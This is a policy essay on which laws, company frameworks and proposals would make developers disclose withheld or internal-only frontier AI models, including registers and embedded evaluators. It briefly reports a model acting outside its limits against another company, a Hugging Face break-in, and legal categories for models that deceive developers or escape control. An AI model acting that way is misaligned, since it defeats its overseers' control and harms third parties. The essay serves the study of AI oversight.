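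### What listed companies must tell investors

In American securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both its probability and the size of its effect, so a 10% chance of losing $20 billion can matter as much as a near-certain loss of $2 billion.

Companies must file a notice within four business days of certain events, such as the departure of a chief executive or a material cybersecurity incident. Withholding a model or pausing training is not on the list, and companies have no general duty to announce material facts as soon as they learn them. In their regular reports, they must discuss known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect the business. They also may not mislead investors. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence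 does not violate the main rule against misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A developer might therefore not have to mention a pause in training if it had never discussed its schedule, but it would have to if it told investors its next model was on schedule when the pause had put that in doubt.

Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed its shares in November, has a stricter rule. Listed companies must disclose material information promptly, but they may wait if they can keep it confidential and announcing it would harm their legitimate business aims. A developer worried about its rivals could often rely on that exception.

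Even when a company has to disclose something, investors may learn little about the danger. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that autonomous abilities "could increase the potential for harm". A company can give such a general warning without naming a model. A withheld model is most likely to be material if the company had expected to earn money from it. A dangerous prototype never intended as a product might not be material, especially at Alphabet or Meta, which earn most of their revenue from advertising.

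### California: public reports at deployment, private ones before

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States and milder than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. It applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

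Whether a developer must publish the public report depends on what counts as deploying a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines deploying as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, but excludes giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it. A restricted release to even one partner is therefore a deployment if the partner does real work with the model. Use by the developer's own staff is not a deployment, however many of them use it. Partners in an early-access programme usually do some real work with the model and some evaluation, so a developer could argue that the programme is mainly evaluation.

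A developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new model, with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The developer does not have to explain why it limited access or mention a stronger model that it kept back.

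The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition does not cover expert help for a human hacker who stays in charge, which was part of the worry about Claude Mythos Preview, or deceptive text, the concern that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-2.

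California law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers need not disclose in the summary whether they plan to release a model or have decided against it. The law doesn't define "internal use", so it is unclear whether a prototype that staff only test counts.

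A developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use. But each developer still decides how thorough its assessments will be.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days of discovering them. A model acting outside its limits and affecting another company, as happened in July, counts as one only if someone is hurt, the harm is catastrophic, or the model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

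The law exempts both the internal-use summaries and the incident reports from California's public records act, so the public cannot request them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. The law does not require a similar report on the summaries, so the public may never learn even how many there were.

Some of SB 53's other provisions could still bring out information about withheld models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, including in voluntary announcements. It may not require a company to correct a statement that was true when made. OpenAI's September announcement of a pause, for example, became outdated six days later. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney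 general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. That list does not include journalists, whom employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told about their companies' unreleased models in November.

### New York: faster reports and a regulator that could ask for more

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses California's definitions of "deploy", "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk". Reports required by the act go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

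| Duty | California | New York | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a newly deployed model | By the time of deployment | By the time of deployment | Yes, with redactions |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | No |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Only anonymised information |
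| Report of an incident that puts lives in imminent danger | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Not as a rule |
| Notice of a material change to the safety framework | Within 30 days, with reasons | Within 30 days, with reasons | Yes, with redactions |
| Largest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | – |

The penalties are small for companies that raise billions of dollars from investors.

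The New York office has two powers that may matter more than the shorter deadline. It can share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, while California's law expressly provides for sharing only employee reports and incident reports. The office can also consider adding reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so New York could try to make developers publish basic facts about withheld models without passing another law, although a developer might challenge such a rule in court.

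Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but does not have to list any models.

### Europe: early notice, with a disputed exemption

The EU AI Act could give officials the earliest notice of an unreleased model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power well in advance, according to the official explanation in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, so they can often tell long before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

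It is doubtful whether this duty applies to a model that never goes on sale. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to the Act's preamble, its rules on models do not cover purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

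A developer that expects to sell a model in Europe should therefore notify the Commission while it is still training the model. If the developer later shelves the model, the Commission will know it existed, but Article 52 does not require the developer to explain what happened to it. A developer that never meant to sell the model has a good argument that it doesn't have to notify anyone. The hardest case is a model that stays in-house but produces training data for a commercial product, because the model may be essential to serving customers who never use it directly.

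The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it can protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The list may therefore contain less information than the notifications the Commission received.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the general-purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is optional (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act itself by demanding information, access to a model or a recall. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to give the Commission's AI Office a detailed Model Report by the time it places a model on the market, with a short extension in some cases.

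Measure 7.1 of the Code requires the developer to explain in its Model Report how it built the model and how people have used it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The developer must also specify how it intends the model to behave, a requirement that GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* examines. The AI Office may thus learn a good deal about a model's internal use, but only once the model is on the market. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety and Security* (2025) treats evaluation as part of a model's whole lifecycle, so a developer may have to assess a model well before it must submit a Model Report. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

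### Federal proposals and a voluntary accord

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ in how far they cover unreleased ones. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator would not necessarily learn about one that its developer had decided not to release.

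The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. A developer could no longer hide a powerful model from the government by keeping it in-house. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow, a limit that would be hard to enforce without information about training. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, and it had one Republican supporter when it appeared.

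Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three would override stronger state laws. But DLA Piper warned in June, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that an earlier federal draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers.

For now, the federal government relies on an accord that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed in September. They promised stronger internal controls, outside audits and reviews by an independent board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed. By 31 December the companies are to hire auditors, form internal monitoring teams and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for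 those controls are due a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They might examine unreleased models, but the timeline is the only one of these commitments that is clearly meant for the public.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. Because of the change, outsiders who know that a model has passed a threshold without the required safeguards can no longer conclude that training has to stop, and must wait for Anthropic to disclose what it decided.

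The same version introduced the public risk reports that later revealed Model 2. The promise to publish them is the strongest standing commitment by a leading developer to disclose unreleased models, but disclosure can be slow. A report may describe the situation 30 days before publication, and the next may follow six months later, so the public could wait about seven months to hear of a model that staff began using just after the cut-off. The policy also focuses on models and their risks, and does not require Anthropic to announce separately when it pauses or reverses training.

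SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework legally binding, but not every promise the company makes. Anthropic published a separate SB 53 compliance framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so California could not necessarily penalise it for abandoning its risk reports.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI promises to publish test results and the reasons for its decision only for major deployments, so its announcement that Astra might be Critical went further than its published commitment. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must publicly acknowledge the change. The framework doesn't require a similar announcement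 when OpenAI keeps a model to itself. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by early September, so both the halt and the publication rule may change.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers some large internal deployments as well as releases. If a model reaches one of the framework's capability thresholds and poses a material risk to public safety that the company has not reduced, Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities, and may also tell other outside organisations. The framework sets no deadline for these disclosures and does not commit the company to telling the public.

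### Three test cases

Suppose a large developer based in California has three models. It gives the first, which is finished, only to partners for their own work. The second is a research prototype that only its staff use. It paused training the third because of something alarming. None has caused a critical safety incident.

| Rule | Partners-only model | Staff-only prototype | Paused training run |
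|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Public report | Confidential summary to the state, if the developer has assessed the risk | No report of the pause |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027, if it applies | Public report | Confidential summary to the state, if the developer has assessed the risk | No report of the pause |
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission, if on the EU market | Disputed | Perhaps notice of the model, but not of the pause |
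| EU Code of Practice, if signed | Model Report to the AI Office, if on the EU market | No Model Report | No Model Report |
| US securities law, if listed | Public disclosure if material | Public disclosure if material, which is less likely | Public disclosure if material, possibly after a delay |
| SAFE AI Act, if passed | Government tests it first | Government tests it first | Government evaluators might learn of it |
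| Anthropic's policy | Public risk report, if the risks are significantly greater | Public risk report, if the risks are significantly greater or it does large-scale autonomous research | No separate announcement |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Public results, if OpenAI considers the deployment major | No public report | No public report |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Possible notice to government, if a serious risk remains | Possible notice to government, if a serious risk remains | Possible notice to government, if a serious risk remains |

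The public would learn that the partners-only model exists and get at least a summary of its catastrophic risks, but might not learn why the developer withheld it from everyone else. The public might not get even this information if all the partners were testers, because the developer would then not have deployed the model under either state's law.

A few California officials would probably hear about the prototype's risks, though perhaps not that the developer had decided against releasing it. Whether the public heard anything would depend largely on which company had built it. Anthropic would have to include a sufficiently dangerous prototype in its next risk report. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could keep the same model out of public view without breaking these commitments, unless the model mattered to investors or either company had made misleading public statements.

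The paused run would most likely stay unknown. The developer might mention the problem in a confidential summary if its staff were already using an early version of the model, but neither California nor New York requires a summary of risks that arise only in training. If the developer stopped early enough, the unfinished model might not count as a frontier model in either state, because both laws count the computing power already used. The developer would still be a frontier developer, because that definition also counts the computing power it intends to use.

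## Who should be told what, and when

If developers immediately announced every decision not to deploy a model, they would close the gaps left by existing laws and policies, but rivals and attackers would read the announcements too. There are several options between announcing everything immediately and disclosing nothing, and they differ mainly in who is told and how soon.

| Design | Benefit it keeps | Cost it avoids | How a developer could game it |
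|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate public notice | Warning time for everyone, and a public record | Months of rumour, and reliance on officials to act | Put off the formal decision so that the deadline never starts, or write a notice that is mostly boasting |
| Public notice after a delay | A public record | Telling rivals the schedule while they can still use it | Ask for one extension after another |
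| Confidential report to a regulator | A warning to officials who may be able to order changes | Telling rivals and attackers anything | Send vague reports, knowing that no outsider will read them |
| Outside evaluators with access inside the company | A check on the developer's account | Publishing trade secrets to prove a claim | Choose friendly evaluators, limit what they see, or redact their evidence |
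| Yearly counts without names | A rough idea of how often developers withhold models | Exposing any one company | Count ten related models as one, or record a dangerous model as a commercial failure |
| Register opened before training ends | A list of all large models, including those nobody releases | Relying on developers to choose which cases to mention | Keep runs just below the size limit, or go on training an old model instead of registering a new one |

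A government could combine several of these. A regulator could keep the register, evaluators could check it, and the public could get a short notice soon and the details later.

### Why a release is a poor trigger

The easiest way to require more disclosure would be to add it to system cards, since developers already publish those when they release a model. But companies are in a hurry just before a release. If they can't launch until a document is finished, they will press their safety staff to finish it on time, even if the work suffers. A rule that applies only at release also encourages people to think that the danger starts at release, and it would reveal nothing about models that are never released.

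Rules that apply only at release could lead to more unreleased models, because each one makes selling a model slightly less attractive than keeping it in-house. A developer that needs the revenue will sell anyway, but one that gains more from using its best model for research might not.

The alternative is a report every three months, whether or not the developer has released anything. It would have to cover any internal model much more capable than the developer's public ones, once staff had used it for a set period. To limit the burden, this requirement could apply only to models above a certain level of capability, and the developer could wait a few months before publishing.

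Which models would count depends on what "well ahead" means. If it means a year's progress at the 2025 pace, Anthropic's Model 2 would not have counted on the company's general capability index, where it was only slightly ahead. It might have counted on the test of whether it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, where it had a much clearer lead. A rule based only on general ability would miss models that are unusually good at building other models.

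Regular reports also have a predictable lag. If a developer publishes a report every T days, and each covers decisions made up to c days before publication, a decision made at a random time goes unreported for c + T/2 days on average and c + T at most. With a 30-day cut-off, the lag for quarterly reports is 75 days on average and 120 at most. For reports every six months, it is about four months on average and seven at most.

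Requiring a report before employees start using a model would remove the lag between use and reporting, but it would bring back the rush at an earlier stage, and companies would resist describing products they had not launched. With quarterly reports, people have to judge each new model partly by evidence about the last one. That is reasonable while progress is steady and a company's safeguards are strong enough for anything it might train in the next six months or so. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, quarterly reporting will be too slow.

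In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) favoured both a system card whenever a developer releases a model or adds a major ability and a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that an independent evaluator should publish a review of these risk reports.

### What to publish and what to share privately

The most detailed proposal about content comes from Charnock and colleagues, who sort the information about a developer's internal models into four categories.

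| Category | What they would publish | What they would share privately | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few standard tests, broad differences from public models, and the model's family after a short delay | The model's family at first, and exactly how the company divides its computing power | Rivals could learn of a new training run, or speed up their own research in response |
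| Usage | The kinds of task that models do, such as coding or generating training data | Where in the training process models work, and how long they work without human direction | The details could reveal valuable working methods |
| Safety mitigations | General methods for shaping a model's behaviour, and an outline of other safeguards | Specifics of the safeguards | Attackers could look for weaknesses |
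| Governance | Summaries of forbidden uses, staff rules and how often the company reviews them | Which employees have access, and details of audits | The company's internal structure is sensitive, and weak rules would embarrass it |

The private information would go to regulators or to trusted evaluators under confidentiality agreements. For companies that cannot answer everything, Charnock and colleagues pick four questions they think offer the most benefit for the least trouble. What worrying behaviour does the developer watch for, and how will it respond? How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones? What safety measures does it use? What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

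They prefer a separate regular report to an extra chapter in the system card, because much internal use is unrelated to any particular release. Following Delaney and colleagues, they also suggest that a developer should update the report whenever something undermines its safety case, meaning its argument, backed by evidence, that a use of a model is safe enough. A large jump in ability would require a full report, but after a quarter with little change, a page confirming the last report might be enough.

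For now, though, Charnock and colleagues would let each company decide which answers to publish. A company could publish the reassuring ones and send the rest to a regulator. They also worry that a company might excuse its own weak rules by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones.

Charnock and colleagues' questions have a more basic gap for withheld models, since none covers whether the developer has decided against releasing a model, or why. A company could answer all of them in full without revealing that it had cancelled a launch or stopped a training run. It would be easy to add a question about which models the developer has decided not to deploy since its last report, and why. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting to come at the start, when a company draws up an inventory of its internal models. Once it has that inventory, it could answer the additional question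 at little extra cost.

### Reporting to governments and other developers

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose a framework that leaves the public out almost entirely. Only governments would receive details of how developers build and use their models, including current and upcoming training runs. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards, including test results, dangerous abilities, near misses and actual harm.

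A developer that withheld a model because of a dangerous ability would therefore tell its competitors about the ability but not how it trained the model. Reports to competitors could also leave out the company's name, though Kolt and colleagues admit readers might guess it from the tests. Governments would get the name. A developer could also limit what it tells each part of government, for example by sending biological findings only to a biosecurity agency.

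To encourage companies to take part, Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute information should receive it. Companies could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages for as long as they reported in good faith. But the leading developer, whose withheld models matter most, would have the weakest reason to join because it has the most to reveal and the least to learn from others.

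A law could require developers to report models they decided not to deploy. For such a requirement, Kolt and colleagues recommend protecting companies from liability arising from their reports, punishing careless or deliberate misreporting, and funding officials with the expertise to understand the reports. They acknowledge that a duty to disclose test results may discourage testing. They also don't settle how to classify some information, since a new method of controlling a model can be both a safety measure that rivals should copy and a commercial secret.

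In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doubts that the private channel between companies would work. She writes that people have tried private sharing between laboratories and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons. In practice, researchers learn what competitors do from published papers, system cards and risk reports. Cotra would make far more of the evidence public, so that scientists outside the industry could use it too. Those scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain much less than company employees from faster development, so they would probably balance safety and speed differently.

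Cotra's argument is strongest for safety methods, which help people only if other companies copy them. It is weaker for the details of a dangerous ability, because each additional reader adds some risk.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

In November 2026 Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for American legislation. Stanton (2026) summarises the proposal in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. It would require every leading developer to give evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Developers would also have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and share sensitive findings with evaluators or regulators. The government could block internal use as well as releases. Under these rules, somebody outside the company should know about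 a withheld model from early on, although the public might not.

Evaluators have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, hopes to become an embedded evaluator. An evaluator inside the company could also notice that a training run had stopped, or that a finished model would not be deployed, without waiting for an announcement.

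Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun receiving this kind of access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

A developer can remove evidence from an outside evaluator's report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

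Even with the redactions, METR's access revealed new information. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said in the public version that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2, but in the private version it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Someone with only the public version would not have known how close the company was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

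METR has also criticised a company that gives it access, writing in a May review that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Other evaluators may be more accommodating, and Cotra points out that if they publish only a verdict, outsiders cannot easily tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one.

The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a more radical alternative, in which AI research is public by default. Evaluators now have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. Under this alternative, a company would instead have to justify each secret. A withheld model would be very hard to hide, but rivals would also get the training methods.

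Other companies' arrangements are less ambitious so far. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The difference matters for withheld models because an assessor that sees only the systems it is studying may never learn that another exists.

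Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a further problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. But its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. A firm investing that much in work with a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give little attention to their findings.

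### A register opened before training ends

Regulators and evaluators can't easily ask about a model they have never heard of, so a register would give them a list. A developer would open a confidential entry when it began a training run above a certain size, stating the run's purpose and the planned safety tests. Later it would have to close the entry by recording that it had released the model, restricted it, kept it for internal use or abandoned it. If an entry stayed open too long, the regulator would ask why, much as people can ask about overdue results in a register of clinical trials.

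The United States nearly had something similar. An executive order by President Biden required developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and in 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) called the proposal valuable, partly because officials would have learned of plans to train large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In a comment on federal AI policy that year, METR suggested that the government prepare to require reports of large training runs if necessary.

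A developer could evade a size limit by stopping a run just below it and describing any further training as an upgrade. Regulators could prevent this by counting all the computing that went into a model, including any earlier model it was built on. An unregistered run would be harder to detect. Embedded evaluators might find it in the company's computing records, and an employee might report it, which is one more reason for the much stronger whistleblower protections METR has called for.

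The regulator could publish yearly totals from the register without naming companies, but this would protect them less than it might seem, because so few companies train the most capable models. If three developers report a total of seven withheld models, a developer that withheld two knows that the other two developers withheld five between them. If only two developers report, each can work out the other's number. Publishing a range, such as "five to ten", would hide more from rivals but give everyone else less information.

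### A sample entry

A public notice about a withheld model could fit on one page. The company and the model in this example are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | K7Q2M |
| Developer | Larkfield AI |
| Decision | Withheld from general release on 3 March 2027 |
| Date of this notice | 17 March 2027 |
| Current use | About 60 employees use the model for security research. One outside evaluator has access. |
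| Main reason | Safety. In tests, the model could break into simulated company networks without human help. |
| Other reasons | Quality. Safeguards strict enough to prevent this also blocked 15% of harmless requests. |
| Comparison with public models | Far better at hacking than Larkfield's best public model, and about equal at other tasks |
| Evidence | The model completed 9 of 20 simulated attacks, and Larkfield's best public model completed 1. Before training ended, Larkfield had registered a limit of 4 for general release. |
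| Outside check | The evaluator repeated the test and got 8 of 20. It agrees with the decision but thinks that 60 users are too many. |
| What others can do | Larkfield has told software makers about the flaws that the model found. Businesses should install security updates promptly. |
| Redacted until the makers fix the flaws, or until 17 June 2027 at the latest | Names of the affected products |
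| Redacted until 17 September 2027, or until release if that is earlier | The model's family and size, and any plans for a successor |
| Redacted with no end date, subject to yearly review by the regulator | Training methods and protection against theft |
| Next update | 15 June 2027, or within 14 days of any change |

The regulator and the evaluator would get the full version within three days of the decision. The public would wait two weeks so that Larkfield could contact software makers first. The reference is random because rivals could use consecutive numbers to work out how many runs developers had registered.

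Larkfield has to give all its reasons because a company that could give just one would pick the most flattering. The evaluator writes its own line, which Larkfield cannot edit. Because Larkfield registered its limit of 4 before it had the results, readers can see that it followed its own rule. If it later releases the model with a score of 9, they can ask what has changed.

A rival would still learn that this level of hacking ability is possible, but not how Larkfield achieved it. It would learn the model's size six months later, when this would probably help it less.

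A developer could use the same form for a training pause, replacing the test scores with the date and conditions for resuming. The 14-day rule for updates would have required OpenAI to announce its October restart at least eight days sooner than it did.

### Small developers, commercial cancellations and dangerous knowledge

Most small developers would never have to fill in this form, because they don't train models large enough to require it. But a company of 30 people might adapt an existing model for biology, then shelve it after finding that it could help someone make a weapon. A limit based on the size of the training run would probably miss this case. Biden's order dealt with part of the problem by setting a limit a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on genetic data. A more general solution is to require a notice from any developer that finds a sufficiently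 dangerous ability in a model of any size.

A small company has no department for such paperwork, so its notice could cover only the decision, the reason for it, how the model is being used now, whether outsiders have checked it, and when the next update is due. The regulator could supply an evaluator. Credibility is a harder problem, because a start-up looking for investors has an obvious motive to announce that its model is too dangerous to sell. If nobody independent has examined the model, the notice should say so.

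Suppose a large developer cancels a finished model because it would cost more to run than customers would pay. If public models can already do everything it can, a notice would be of little use to the public, and rivals would learn about the company's costs from it. The developer should close the entry in the confidential register as a commercial cancellation, and the regulator should count it in a separate yearly total. But if the model is well ahead of public ones and employees keep using it, the developer should publish a notice, whatever its reason for not selling the model.

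Companies would be tempted to record awkward safety decisions as commercial ones. An evaluator could check for this by reading a random sample of the entries marked commercial, or all of them if there are only about ten. If two of a developer's ten commercial entries were really about safety, an evaluator who reads three has a 53% chance of picking at least one of the two. Reading five raises the chance to 78%. Checking works only if the files contain the evidence, which is a good reason to require developers to file their test results before they decide what to do with the model.

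The form works least well for a hazard that publication would make worse. For example, a model might find an unexpected way to make a common virus more dangerous. Kolt and colleagues would normally share evidence of dangerous abilities with other developers and outside experts, but here even that group may be too large. The details should go to a biosecurity agency and perhaps a few specialists who can work on a defence. In the public notice, the developer could disclose only that the risk is biological.

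In rare cases, the wrong person might learn where to look even from the word "biological". The developer could then publish only that it has withheld a model because of a serious hazard, along with a hash of the full entry so that people can later check that the text hasn't changed. If the entry is short, someone could work out the text by hashing likely wordings and comparing the results. To prevent this, the developer should add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and reveal the string when it reveals the text.

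A company would be tempted to use this exception to hide an embarrassing result, so it should not be able to grant the exception to itself. The biosecurity agency would have to confirm within two weeks that a fuller notice would be dangerous, and reconsider its decision every six months. The redaction should end once a defence is widely available or other researchers have published the same finding.
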